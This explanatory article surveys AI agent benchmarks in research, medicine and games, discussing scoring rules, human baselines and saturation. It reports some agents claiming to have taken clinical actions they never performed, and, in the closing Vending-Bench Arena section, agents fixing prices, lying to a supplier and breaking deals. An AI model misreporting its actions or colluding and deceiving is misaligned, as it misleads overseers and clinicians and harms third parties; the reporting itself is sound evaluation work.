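PaperBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, withholds the code. The agent reads a machine-learning paper, writes the programs from scratch and runs the experiments, and it may not visit the authors' own repository. The authors helped to write a rubric for each paper, with about 400 criteria on average. The rubric is a tree. At the ends of its branches are criteria that the agent either meets or doesn't, and each branch's score is the weighted average of what hangs from it. A tiny invented example has three branches:

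| Branch | Weight | Criteria | Branch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 2 | New training method (weight 3, met); data loading (weight 1, met) | 1.00 |
| Execution | 1 | Main experiment ran (weight 1, met); comparison ran (weight 1, not met) | 0.50 |
| Results | 2 | Main accuracy matches the paper (weight 3, not met); larger models do better (weight 1, met) | 0.25 |

The total is (2 × 1.00 + 1 × 0.50 + 2 × 0.25) / 5, or 60%, although the agent did not reproduce the paper's main result. Agents in 2025 earned most of their credit for writing code and very little for matching results. An LLM judge applies the rubric, because a human expert would need tens of hours per paper.

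OpenAI also had machine-learning PhDs attempt three of the papers. Their best attempts averaged 41% after 48 hours, while OpenAI's o1 model scored 27% on the same papers. The human score suggests that most skilled people could not reach 100% in that time.

### Beating a measured result

MLE-bench (Chan and colleagues, 2024) uses old contests from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate machine-learning model for a given dataset. The agent typically has 24 hours to train a model and submit its predictions. The grader scores the predictions with the contest's usual metric and ranks them against the human teams' entries. In a contest with at least 1,000 teams, the top 10% earn a bronze medal or better. The main result is the share of contests in which the agent would have won any medal.

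The medals are approximate. Kaggle doesn't publish most of its test data, so the benchmark scores agents on new test sets, while the human scores come from the original ones. Many of the human teams competed years ago, with older tools. An agent that wins medals in most contests therefore isn't necessarily better than 90% of today's competitors.

RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, gives agents and experts the same tasks and the same amount of time. One task is to speed up a program for a graphics chip. Another is to use small experiments to predict the best settings for a large training run. The starting solution scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1, and scores above 1 are possible.

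With two hours, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total they scored about twice as high as the agents. Agents quickly found some improvement but gained less from extra time than the experts did. That weakness has probably shrunk a great deal. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models are quickly getting better at the skills that matter for AI research, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure.

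| Benchmark | Size | Human baseline | Best result at launch | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciCode | 80 problems, 338 functions | None | 4.6% of problems | Just over half of functions, late 2025 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 tasks | None | 42%, best of three attempts | About a third in single runs, 2025 |
| CORE-Bench | 270 tasks from 90 papers | None | 21.5% | 95.5%, December 2025 |
| PaperBench | 20 papers, 8,316 criteria | 41% on three papers | 21% | – |
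| MLE-bench | 75 contests | Kaggle rankings | Medals in 16.9% | Medals in 64.4%, February 2026 |
| RE-Bench | 7 tasks | 71 attempts by 61 experts | Ahead of experts at 2 hours, behind at 8 | – |

### Tasks from working scientists

Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, released in August 2026, uses the Terminal-Bench format for tasks that scientists contributed from their own research. In one task, the agent classifies 40 lakes on the Greenland ice sheet by how they drained, using satellite images and an expert's written instructions. In another, it proves an inequality in a form that the proof checker Lean accepts.

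Researchers proposed 920 tasks for Terminal-Bench-Science, and 70 were released. According to Terminal-Bench, reviewers rejected tasks that leading models could already solve easily, so the best launch score, 30.0% for Claude Opus 5, was low partly by design. Scores rose quickly, and by late October GPT-6 Astra led with 68.1%, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* page.

| Field | Tasks | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
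|---|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | 19 | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| Physical sciences | 17 | 58.8% | 60.8% |
| Earth sciences | 8 | 79.2% | 62.5% |
| Mathematical sciences | 17 | 80.4% | 76.5% |
| Engineering sciences | 9 | 70.4% | 63.0% |
| All | 70 | 68.1% | 63.3% |

Some of the jump may come from how the reviewers chose the tasks. They calibrated the set against Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so it contains many tasks that those two models happened to fail, and a newer model with different weaknesses would score higher as a result. But a rise from 30% to 68% is too large for this to be the main explanation. The scores by field are much less certain than the total, since a single task in the Earth sciences is worth more than 12 points. There is no human baseline. A run by GPT-6 Astra cost about $24 on average.

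BixBench, a biology benchmark that the research lab FutureHouse published in 2025, gives agents real data and asks them roughly 300 questions that require analyzing it, such as how many genes are more active in one group of samples than in another. The better of the two models tested at launch, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 17% of the questions correctly. Both models are now so old that the life-science row above is a better guide to what agents can do.

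AstaBench, a collection of research tests by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), includes tasks in which the agent must carry a project from idea to conclusion, which none of the tasks above requires. Ai2 (2026) reports that the agents in its first results did reasonably well at literature search and running code, but much worse at whole projects.

### TasteVal: choosing the next experiment

Researchers use "taste" to mean the ability to choose good problems, design good experiments and draw the right conclusions. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures the last two. The model under test describes an experiment but never writes code. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, carries out the experiment and reports the result, and the model then decides what to try next. The model has 40 hours of computing time on one GPU. The eight tasks include selecting training data and fine-tuning models,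 and each has a numerical score. The task details are secret to prevent contamination.

Twenty-four experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each task became the baseline. The main measure is a multiplier, the computing time the expert needed to reach a score divided by the time the model needed. A model that takes 20 hours to reach the expert's 40-hour score has a multiplier of 2, while one that ends after 40 hours with a score the expert reached after 10 has a multiplier of 0.25.

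Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This means it reached the expert's result faster, not that its own result was 2.3 times as good. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months, while the quality of their final results has doubled about every 15 months.

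The experts were still better at telling whether a small gain was real. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model search the literature to check how original 540 of the submissions were. Most used a known recipe or combined known parts, and a few changed a part. None contained a new part, and neither did any of the experts' submissions. TasteVal therefore compares how well people and models select and combine known methods, which is a large part of machine-learning research, but it provides almost no evidence about which of them is better at inventing new ones.

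Anthropic has a similarly named test, TASTE, in which a model picks the better of two proposals for AI safety research. It has 92 pairs, and researchers agree with its answer key about 77% of the time. The key consists of experts' preferences, so a model that spotted a good idea the experts had undervalued would lose points.

### Open questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. One was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect that new data no longer resembles the data a model was built for. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for running the model, more money for graphics chips, and web access. The original authors then reviewed its papers as if for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

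They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents handled the engineering without help, running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashed servers, although nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on technical errors. Their first hypotheses also resembled those of the human authors. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave them up when the results were weak. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

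The agents also had other AI tools review their drafts. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that human reviewers later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of designing a better experiment. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Two papers are a small sample, but when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness, nearly all of the same failures occurred. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions themselves, so they may have been biased against a different approach. Blind review would avoid this bias but has other problems. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the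 review were repeated. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only those accepted.

### Why the results differ

Claude Opus 4.8, the model behind the two rejected papers, did nearly as well as the best experts on TasteVal, with a multiplier of 0.84. A difference in model strength therefore can't fully explain the contrast between these studies. A more likely reason is the feedback. In TasteVal, every experiment returns a score, usually within minutes of training ending, and the model can keep any change that raises it. An agent working on an open question has to decide for itself what would count as evidence, and whether a failed experiment means that the idea is bad or that the test was too small.

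Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of this explanation by hiding the scoring rule and the validation data on four tasks. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts' baseline also came from the version with visible scores, and their performance might have dropped just as much without those scores.

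Real research jobs mix both kinds of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the tasks that the company's researchers give them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October, agents working without human help completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

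These figures don't come from a fixed set of tasks, so they partly reflect what researchers chose to delegate. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. An agent that split its work evenly between the two would succeed 52% of the time. With three monitoring tasks for every coding task, the same agent would succeed about 66% of the time. Feedback doesn't fully explain the gap between the two rates, since serving code can be tested for speed and correctness.

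Agents did little of the planning. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, which covers an earlier OpenAI report, describes their work as mostly coding, running evaluations, fixing infrastructure and monitoring experiments. In the November interviews, OpenAI's researchers still complained about agents' research judgment. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

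## How is medical work tested?

A medical exam question supplies the symptoms, history and test results, and usually a list of possible answers. Language models' best score on questions from the US licensing exam rose from 38% in September 2021 to 90% in November 2023. *AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2024) cites a score of 87% for human experts. A doctor with a new patient starts with far less information and has to find out what is wrong by asking questions and choosing tests, then act on the answer by writing prescriptions, referrals and notes.

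### HealthBench: grading a conversation

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests conversation rather than action. The model gets a conversation with a patient or a clinician and writes the next reply, without tools or records. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that the benchmark contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 grading criteria, and that OpenAI built it with 262 physicians.

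Each HealthBench criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, according to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026). Criteria with negative points describe things a reply should avoid. A reply's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the total of the positive points.

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to call an ambulance now | +10 | Met | Met |
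| Asks whether he is breathing normally | +6 | Not met | Met |
| Explains that this could be a heart attack | +4 | Met | Met |
| Suggests waiting to see if the pain passes | −8 | Not met | Met |
| Score | | 14/20 = 70% | 12/20 = 60% |

Reply B contains dangerous advice but scores only ten points lower, because its other content makes up for most of the penalty.

Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, but the criteria may still be flawed. *GAPS* (2025) objects that they have no formal link to the strength of the medical evidence. In *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), a language model checked the criteria of a later version, HealthBench Professional, and flagged 65% of them as misaligned or too rigid, though physicians might disagree with many of those flags.

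The original HealthBench also no longer separates models well. *InclusionMed* (InclusionMed Collaboration, 2026) tested eight models of very different strength on it and dropped it from its index because the models' scores were too close together. It kept HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 cases based on clinicians' questions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7 on that test, while GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 alone and 59.0 inside a product for clinicians from OpenAI, which also made the test.

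### AgentClinic: an appointment with a simulated patient

AgentClinic turns exam questions and hospital cases into simulated appointments. It divides the facts of each case among language models. The patient agent has the symptoms and history, the measurement agent has the test results, and a moderator has the correct diagnosis. The doctor agent, the model being tested, must get the information it needs for a diagnosis from the patient and measurement agents within 20 exchanges.

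Claude 3.5 Sonnet diagnosed 62% of the exam-based cases correctly and GPT-4 diagnosed 52%. Some models' accuracy was less than a tenth of their exam score, and exam scores only weakly predicted accuracy on these cases. Part of the drop may come from no longer having a list of answers to choose from. But gathering information also matters, since GPT-4's accuracy fell to 25% when it had only 10 exchanges.

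Testers can also give an agent any of more than 20 biases by adding a line to its instructions. For example, a patient may distrust the doctor because of the doctor's sexual orientation, or a doctor may fixate on a recent case. Biases like the doctor's fixation lowered the accuracy of Mixtral, an open model, from 37% to 29%. No bias lowered GPT-4's accuracy by more than about four points, but this doesn't show that GPT-4 is unbiased, since it openly refused to play the part in 25 of 215 conversations in the gender-bias test.

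The simulated patients are only moderately realistic. Three clinicians gave them an average of 6.7 out of 10 and complained that they talked too much and repeated the doctor's questions. The model used for the patient may also affect the doctor's score. When GPT-4 played the doctor, its accuracy was 52% with a GPT-4 patient and 46% with a Mixtral patient.

### The Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark: a price on each test

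An agent in AgentClinic can order any test at no cost. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark from Microsoft that puts prices on tests. It uses 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. The agent or physician sees two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis.

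A language model called the gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals only what the agent asks for. If the agent orders a test that the published case doesn't mention, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result. In early trials it answered "Not Available" instead, which revealed that the agent was pursuing the wrong line of inquiry.

In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had secretly drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered expensive tests, including a brain scan and a recording of brain activity, and gave the wrong diagnosis. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, considered poisons available in a hospital and asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests. The patient admitted drinking it, and a test for toxic alcohols confirmed this.

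| | o3 alone | MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Wrong | Correct |
| Cost | $3,431 | $795 |

The cost is the price of the tests, taken from a US health system's price list, plus $300 for each visit. A visit ends when the agent orders a test, and asking more questions before then adds no cost. To measure accuracy, a second language model compares the diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale, and a score of 4 or more counts as correct. A diagnosis gets 4 if it names the right disease but misses a detail that would hardly change the treatment, and 3 if it names the right type of disease but the wrong cause.

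| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

MAI-DxO is a harness in which one model plays five doctors, including one who challenges the leading diagnosis and one who looks for cheaper tests. Without the harness, o3's instructions tell it to order enough tests and don't mention cost. Some of MAI-DxO's savings may therefore come simply from telling the model that cost matters.

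The comparison with physicians is also less fair than it looks in the table. The 21 participants, from the US and UK, were all generalists, while many of the cases would normally go to a specialist. Nori and colleagues didn't let them use search engines, language models or any other outside resource, because the cases are online and a search could have revealed the answers. But doctors normally look things up and consult colleagues. The physicians spent about 12 minutes per case, and the best of them got 41% right.

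Some of the cases could have been in the models' training data, which might have given them an advantage. To check, Nori and colleagues set aside the 56 most recent cases, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended. The models did at least as well on these as on the other cases, so memory doesn't explain the result.

### MedAgentBench: reading a record and changing it

Acting on a diagnosis usually means changing the patient's electronic health record. *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) has 300 tasks based on the records of 100 real patients, with identifying details removed. Half of the tasks only require the agent to look something up, such as the latest magnesium level, while the rest may also require it to write to the record. One task is to check a patient's potassium and, if it is below 3.5, order 10 units of potassium for every 0.1 below that. For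 a level of 3.2, the correct order is 30 units.

When the benchmark launched, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best overall score, with 85% on the reading tasks and 54% on the writing tasks. Most models were better at reading, though Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 53% on reading and 71% on writing. Some failures were format errors, such as replying with a sentence when the grader required a number. By July 2026, *Cura 1T* (2026) reported 94.0% for its own medical model and 93.7% for the best general one, so the benchmark is close to saturation.

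The success rate treats all errors alike, but some are more dangerous than others. A doctor may notice a wrong lab value in an answer, while a wrong order can reach the patient. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) therefore grades errors by potential harm. A dose ten times too high is in the top category, which includes permanent harm and death, and a dose ten times too low is one category down. No clinician has reviewed these categories.

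Ghafouri also planted 416 errors in correct runs to test MedAgentBench's grader. The grader detected 91% of them, but it passed all 38 runs in which the agent ordered treatment or a test without first checking the relevant lab result. The orders in those runs were right only because the original runs had included the check. Such errors were rare in ordinary runs. A stricter checker found a missing lab check in 9 of the 587 runs that the grader had passed.

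A more basic limitation is that MedAgentBench never carries out the agent's orders. It checks that the order is readable, tells the agent that the order succeeded, and grades the text. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that agents sometimes sent an order to an address where a real record system would have rejected it, and were still told that it had gone through.

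They also ran each task five times with identical inputs. With an 8-billion-parameter model set to produce fairly random output, the orders differed between runs in all 43 tasks where the agent ordered anything. In 28 of them, the runs differed in the dose, the recorded value or the medical code. In 22 of the 43, the benchmark gave the same failing grade every time, so the score didn't reveal the inconsistency. Leading models are probably much more consistent than this small one.

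### PhysicianBench: carrying out the whole plan

In *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026), a successor from the same Stanford group, the agent does carry out the orders. The 100 tasks are adapted from real cases in which a primary care doctor asked a specialist for written advice, and they take an average of 27 tool calls each. The grader checks the record system for the prescriptions and referrals the agent was supposed to create, and an LLM judge assesses much of the reasoning and the notes. A task counts as solved only if the agent passes every checkpoint.

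GPT-5.5 led at launch, solving 46% of tasks in a single run and 28% in all three runs. In November, *InclusionMed* reported 62% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 61% for Claude Opus 5.5. With one run on each of 100 tasks, a one-point gap doesn't show which model is better. The checkpoints also show where the top ten models on its index went wrong.

| Type of checkpoint | Example | Median failure rate |
|---|---|---|
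| Finding data | Retrieve the relevant lab results | 4.9% |
| Reasoning | Calculate the patient's risk of a stroke | 12.8% |
| Acting | Prescribe a statin in the right dose range | 17.4% |
| Documenting | Write a plan with no unsafe advice | 14.6% |

Reading is now fairly reliable, and acting is the weakest step. A task has almost seven checkpoints on average, so small failure rates add up. Claude Fable 5.1 failed about 9% of all checkpoints but 38% of the tasks.

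Liu and colleagues examined the failures of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 and found that the most common error in acting was writing the correct order in the notes but never placing it. A clinician reading the notes would think the patient was getting the drug. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents that talk to patients, similarly found that some agents claimed to have taken clinical actions without making the necessary tool calls.

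### Do the scores predict results with real people?

Evidence from outside the simulations is mixed. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the public ten invented medical scenarios. The language models alone identified a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People using the same models identified one in less than 35% of cases, no better than people using another source of their choice. Neither exam scores nor tests with simulated patients predicted this failure. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for details that people leave out.

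*AI-based clinical decision support for primary care* (Korom et al., 2025) reports more encouraging results from Kenyan clinics. It compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI assistant that warned them about possible mistakes. Clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. They still made all the decisions, so the study supports using AI for a second opinion, not as an agent that places orders itself. Neither study shows whether a model that scores 62% on PhysicianBench would serve patients better than one that scores 46%.

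The Oxford result supports the objection that simulated patients are too easy to talk to. Microsoft's gatekeeper, for example, answers precisely and in clinical language, while a real patient may forget or misunderstand. Nori and colleagues reply that they meant the gatekeeper to supply facts reliably, so that the test would isolate diagnostic reasoning. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its answers found problems in only eight, none of which gave away the diagnosis. Their review shows that the gatekeeper follows its rules, but not that an agent could get the same facts from a frightened or confused person.

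The choice of cases is another weakness. Journals publish cases because they are unusual, and none of Microsoft's 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the benchmark can't show how often an agent would wrongly diagnose a disease in such patients. Nori and colleagues concede this and call for trials in everyday care. PhysicianBench is closer to routine work, but all its records come from Stanford. Across the five benchmarks in *InclusionMed*, 318 of the 338 tasks with an identifiable location are set in the United States, and none of the five mainly tests how well agents help patients directly.

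## What do games measure?

Games avoid most of the grading problems that medical tests have. The rules determine who has won, so a benchmark needs no LLM judge. A game can last for thousands of moves, designers can make it easier or harder, and a program can generate levels that no agent has seen. It is less clear what a good score means outside the game.

Most games mix several skills, but an agent can have one and lack another.

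| Skill | Example | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Finding a coin hidden in a house | Searching the same rooms again |
| Spatial reasoning | Pushing boxes through a maze | Pushing a box into a corner, where it stays |
| Memory | Recognizing a type of switch seen hours earlier | Deleting the note that describes it |
| Learning unknown rules | Finding out what each button does | Pressing buttons without drawing conclusions |
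| Modeling an opponent | Noticing that a poker player folds too often | Playing the same way against everyone |

### BALROG: from simple grids to NetHack

*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) combines six existing games of very different difficulty. Programs generate the levels, so an agent is unlikely to get the same level twice.

| Game | What the agent does | Time for people to master it | Score |
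|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | Follows instructions such as "go to the blue ball" | Seconds | Pass or fail |
| TextWorld | Explores and cooks in a house described in words | Minutes | Share of subtasks |
| Crafter | Gathers resources, makes tools and survives | Hours | Share of milestones |
| Baba Is AI | Changes the rules by pushing word blocks | Hours | Pass or fail |
| MiniHack | Gets through mazes, fights and box puzzles | Hours | Pass or fail |
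| NetHack | Descends through a dungeon full of monsters | Years | Progress |

According to Epoch AI's *BALROG* page, NetHack progress depends on the deepest dungeon level and the highest experience level the agent reaches. This partial credit matters because no agent came close to winning, and even the best, OpenAI's o1-preview, made only about 1.5% progress. Averaged over all six games, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 32.6% and GPT-4o 32.3%.

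Models sometimes failed even when they had the relevant knowledge. GPT-4o often died in NetHack from eating rotten food, although when asked, it correctly said that rotten food was dangerous, so a written exam on the game would not have revealed this failure.

Paglieri and colleagues also tested the models with a picture of the game added to the text. GPT-4o's average fell to 22.6%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose to 35.5%. TextWorld has no pictures, so these averages presumably cover only the other five games. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored zero on TextWorld because Google's safety filter blocked it, so leaving out that game could alone explain most of the model's apparent gain. Its text-only average was 21.0% over all six games and 25.2% without TextWorld, compared with 25.8% with pictures.

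In 2024 Paglieri and colleagues concluded that reliable decisions based on images were far out of reach. That conclusion is now out of date, because in 2026 Claude Fable 5 finished a whole Pokémon game from raw screenshots, as shown in the YouTube time-lapse *Claude Fable 5 beats Pokémon FireRed only using vision*.

### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

Unlike BALROG, which gives the agent the rules, the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives it almost no instructions: "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colors and can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. It has to act to find out what the keys do, which object it controls and what counts as winning. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, and their designers tried to avoid any resemblance to existing video games.

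There are 135 games, 110 of them private. Ten members of the public tried each one, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games because every game passed this test, but a typical person would not necessarily finish them all.

An agent's score for a level is (h/a)², where h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the agent takes. The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among people who completed the level. Every action counts toward a, including those taken only to learn the rules, but thinking does not. Later levels have more weight because the agent must combine what it learned in earlier ones. An invented game with five levels shows how this works.

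| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 15 | 15 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 40 | 25% |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | 120 | 6.25% |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | Not completed | 0% |

The weighted average is 400/15, or 27%, even though the agent completed four of the five levels. A low score can mean that an agent doesn't understand the game or that it learns slowly. An agent that beats the baseline on a level earns a small bonus, but the bonus can't make up for levels it didn't complete.

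Scores rose from almost zero to the maximum in eight months. The later figures come from ARC Prize's *Results* page and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, provider adapter | 99.9% |
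| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

The benchmark is saturated at the top, though it still separates weaker models. Grok 4.7, for instance, scored 10% in September.

The two scores for GPT-6 Astra reflect a dispute about harnesses that began at launch. The foundation had hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games and tried these harnesses on other games. With such a harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% in one game, but in another it scored 0% with or without one. The foundation concluded that scores achieved with a harness made for these games mostly measure its designers' ingenuity, and it kept such harnesses off the official leaderboard.

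The provider adapter, by contrast, contains no advice about the games. In the standard harness, the model carries only its written notes from one move to the next. The adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compresses the record when it gets too long, as OpenAI's own products can. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7% at every level of reasoning effort with the adapter, but between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard harness. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from losing earlier reasoning rather than from failing to understand the games. The adapter is the fairer comparison with people, who also keep their memory between moves, while the standard harness tests every company's model under the same conditions. ARC Prize now reports both, and the near-perfect scores in its main list appear to come from the adapter.

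With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, but a run over the 55 test games cost about $19,000, or $340 per game. The human testers earned about $13 per game, plus $5 for each game they completed.

Training on similar games may have helped models. ARC Prize suspects that models trained on puzzles like those in its two earlier tests, since Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' color code in its reasoning without having been told it. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 deliberately use different mechanics from the public ones, so practicing on games like the public ones would help less. Researchers disagree about which skill held models back. ARC Prize argued that perception was not the obstacle, because a model with the right harness won through the same interface. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception matters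 more than planning.

### Learning with practice

ARC-AGI-3 games take a person minutes, while a single playthrough of Earthborne Rangers, a fairly obscure board game, takes an experienced person two to four hours. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* tests whether agents get better at this game with practice. The agent plays ten times and takes notes. Its score is the number of objectives, out of 21, that it completes in the better of its last two playthroughs.

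In Epoch AI's first experiments, agents hardly improved with practice. GPT-6 Astra then scored above the median human, partly by exploiting one card that lets a player skip much of the game's strategy. The best human player had found the same trick. Epoch AI banned the card, and GPT-6 Astra's published score comes from the version without it. By October, in one version of the test, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two. The human baseline comes from only 13 players, all from the designers' own networks.

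### Playing against each other

When agents play each other, the test gets harder as the players improve, so it can't saturate in the usual way. *TextArena* (2025) offers more than 57 text games and rates players with TrueSkill, a rating system related to Elo. TrueSkill estimates each player's skill and tracks the uncertainty of that estimate. A new model starts at 25 with an uncertainty of 8.3, and both numbers change after every match.

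*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform on Kaggle where models play chess, poker and Werewolf, a party game in which two secret werewolves try to avoid detection. In chess, a model gets the position but no list of legal moves, and it loses if it proposes four illegal moves in a row. In poker, each pair of models plays 20,000 hands, playing every deal twice with the seats swapped so that both models get the same cards.

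| Model, February 2026 | Chess rating | Poker winnings per 100 hands, in big blinds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1325 | −15.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1297 | +5.5 |
| o3 | 1009 | +29.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +46.6 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | +27.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −94.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +17.6 |

Gemini 3 Pro was the best chess player but lost money at poker, where it folded 44% of the time when its opponent opened with a raise. GPT-5.2, which won the most, folded 8% of the time.

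These numbers depend on who else is playing. Grok 4 came third in poker but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. Its winning margins were large, and it beat GPT-5 mini in 90% of their matches. A player who won 300 big blinds per 100 hands from one weak opponent and lost 7 to each of eight others would average +27, about the same as Grok 4. Without the weak opponent, that player would average −7.

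Elo ratings have the same problem. If agent A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80% of the time, all three win half their games. If three more agents that play exactly like B join, A wins 68% of its games and C only 32%, although none of the agents has changed how it plays. Game Arena's chess ratings are also measured relative to the weakest model, which always gets 0. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues partly correct for this by playing the models against Stockfish, a chess program with adjustable strength, but they still list models joining and retiring as an unsolved problem for comparisons over time.

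Playing an opponent can also require different skills from playing alone. *Orak* (2025) tested models on 12 video games, including the fighting game Street Fighter III. Minitron-8B, a small model, had the best rating when models fought each other, which didn't match the results when each model played alone. Each pair fought only three rounds, so luck may have affected the ratings.

### Vending-Bench: a year in business

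Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is closer to a real job. An agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates, orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and deliveries can be late. The score is the agent's final bank balance, averaged over several runs.

Each step is easy, but it is hard to keep making sensible decisions for a year. In the original *Vending-Bench* (2025), every model broke down in some runs. An agent might misread a delivery date, conclude that its business had failed, and spend the rest of the run on something irrelevant. These breakdowns were not clearly related to when the model's memory filled up, so more memory alone would probably not have prevented them.

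Current agents earn much more. GPT-6 Astra averages $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports averages of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Opus 5 had earned $11,182, plus or minus about $2,100, so the apparent decline from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 could be chance. It is also hard to tell from the balance why an agent did well or badly, a weakness of final scores that *AutoVend* (2026) points out.

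In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email each other. Because they are scored only on money, they have a reason to fix prices, and many have tried.

- In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel, as Futurism reported.
- Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three competitors to propose fixing prices. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, it also planned to make a rival depend on it for supplies, and it lied to a supplier about having a cheaper offer.
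- GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon undercut it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).
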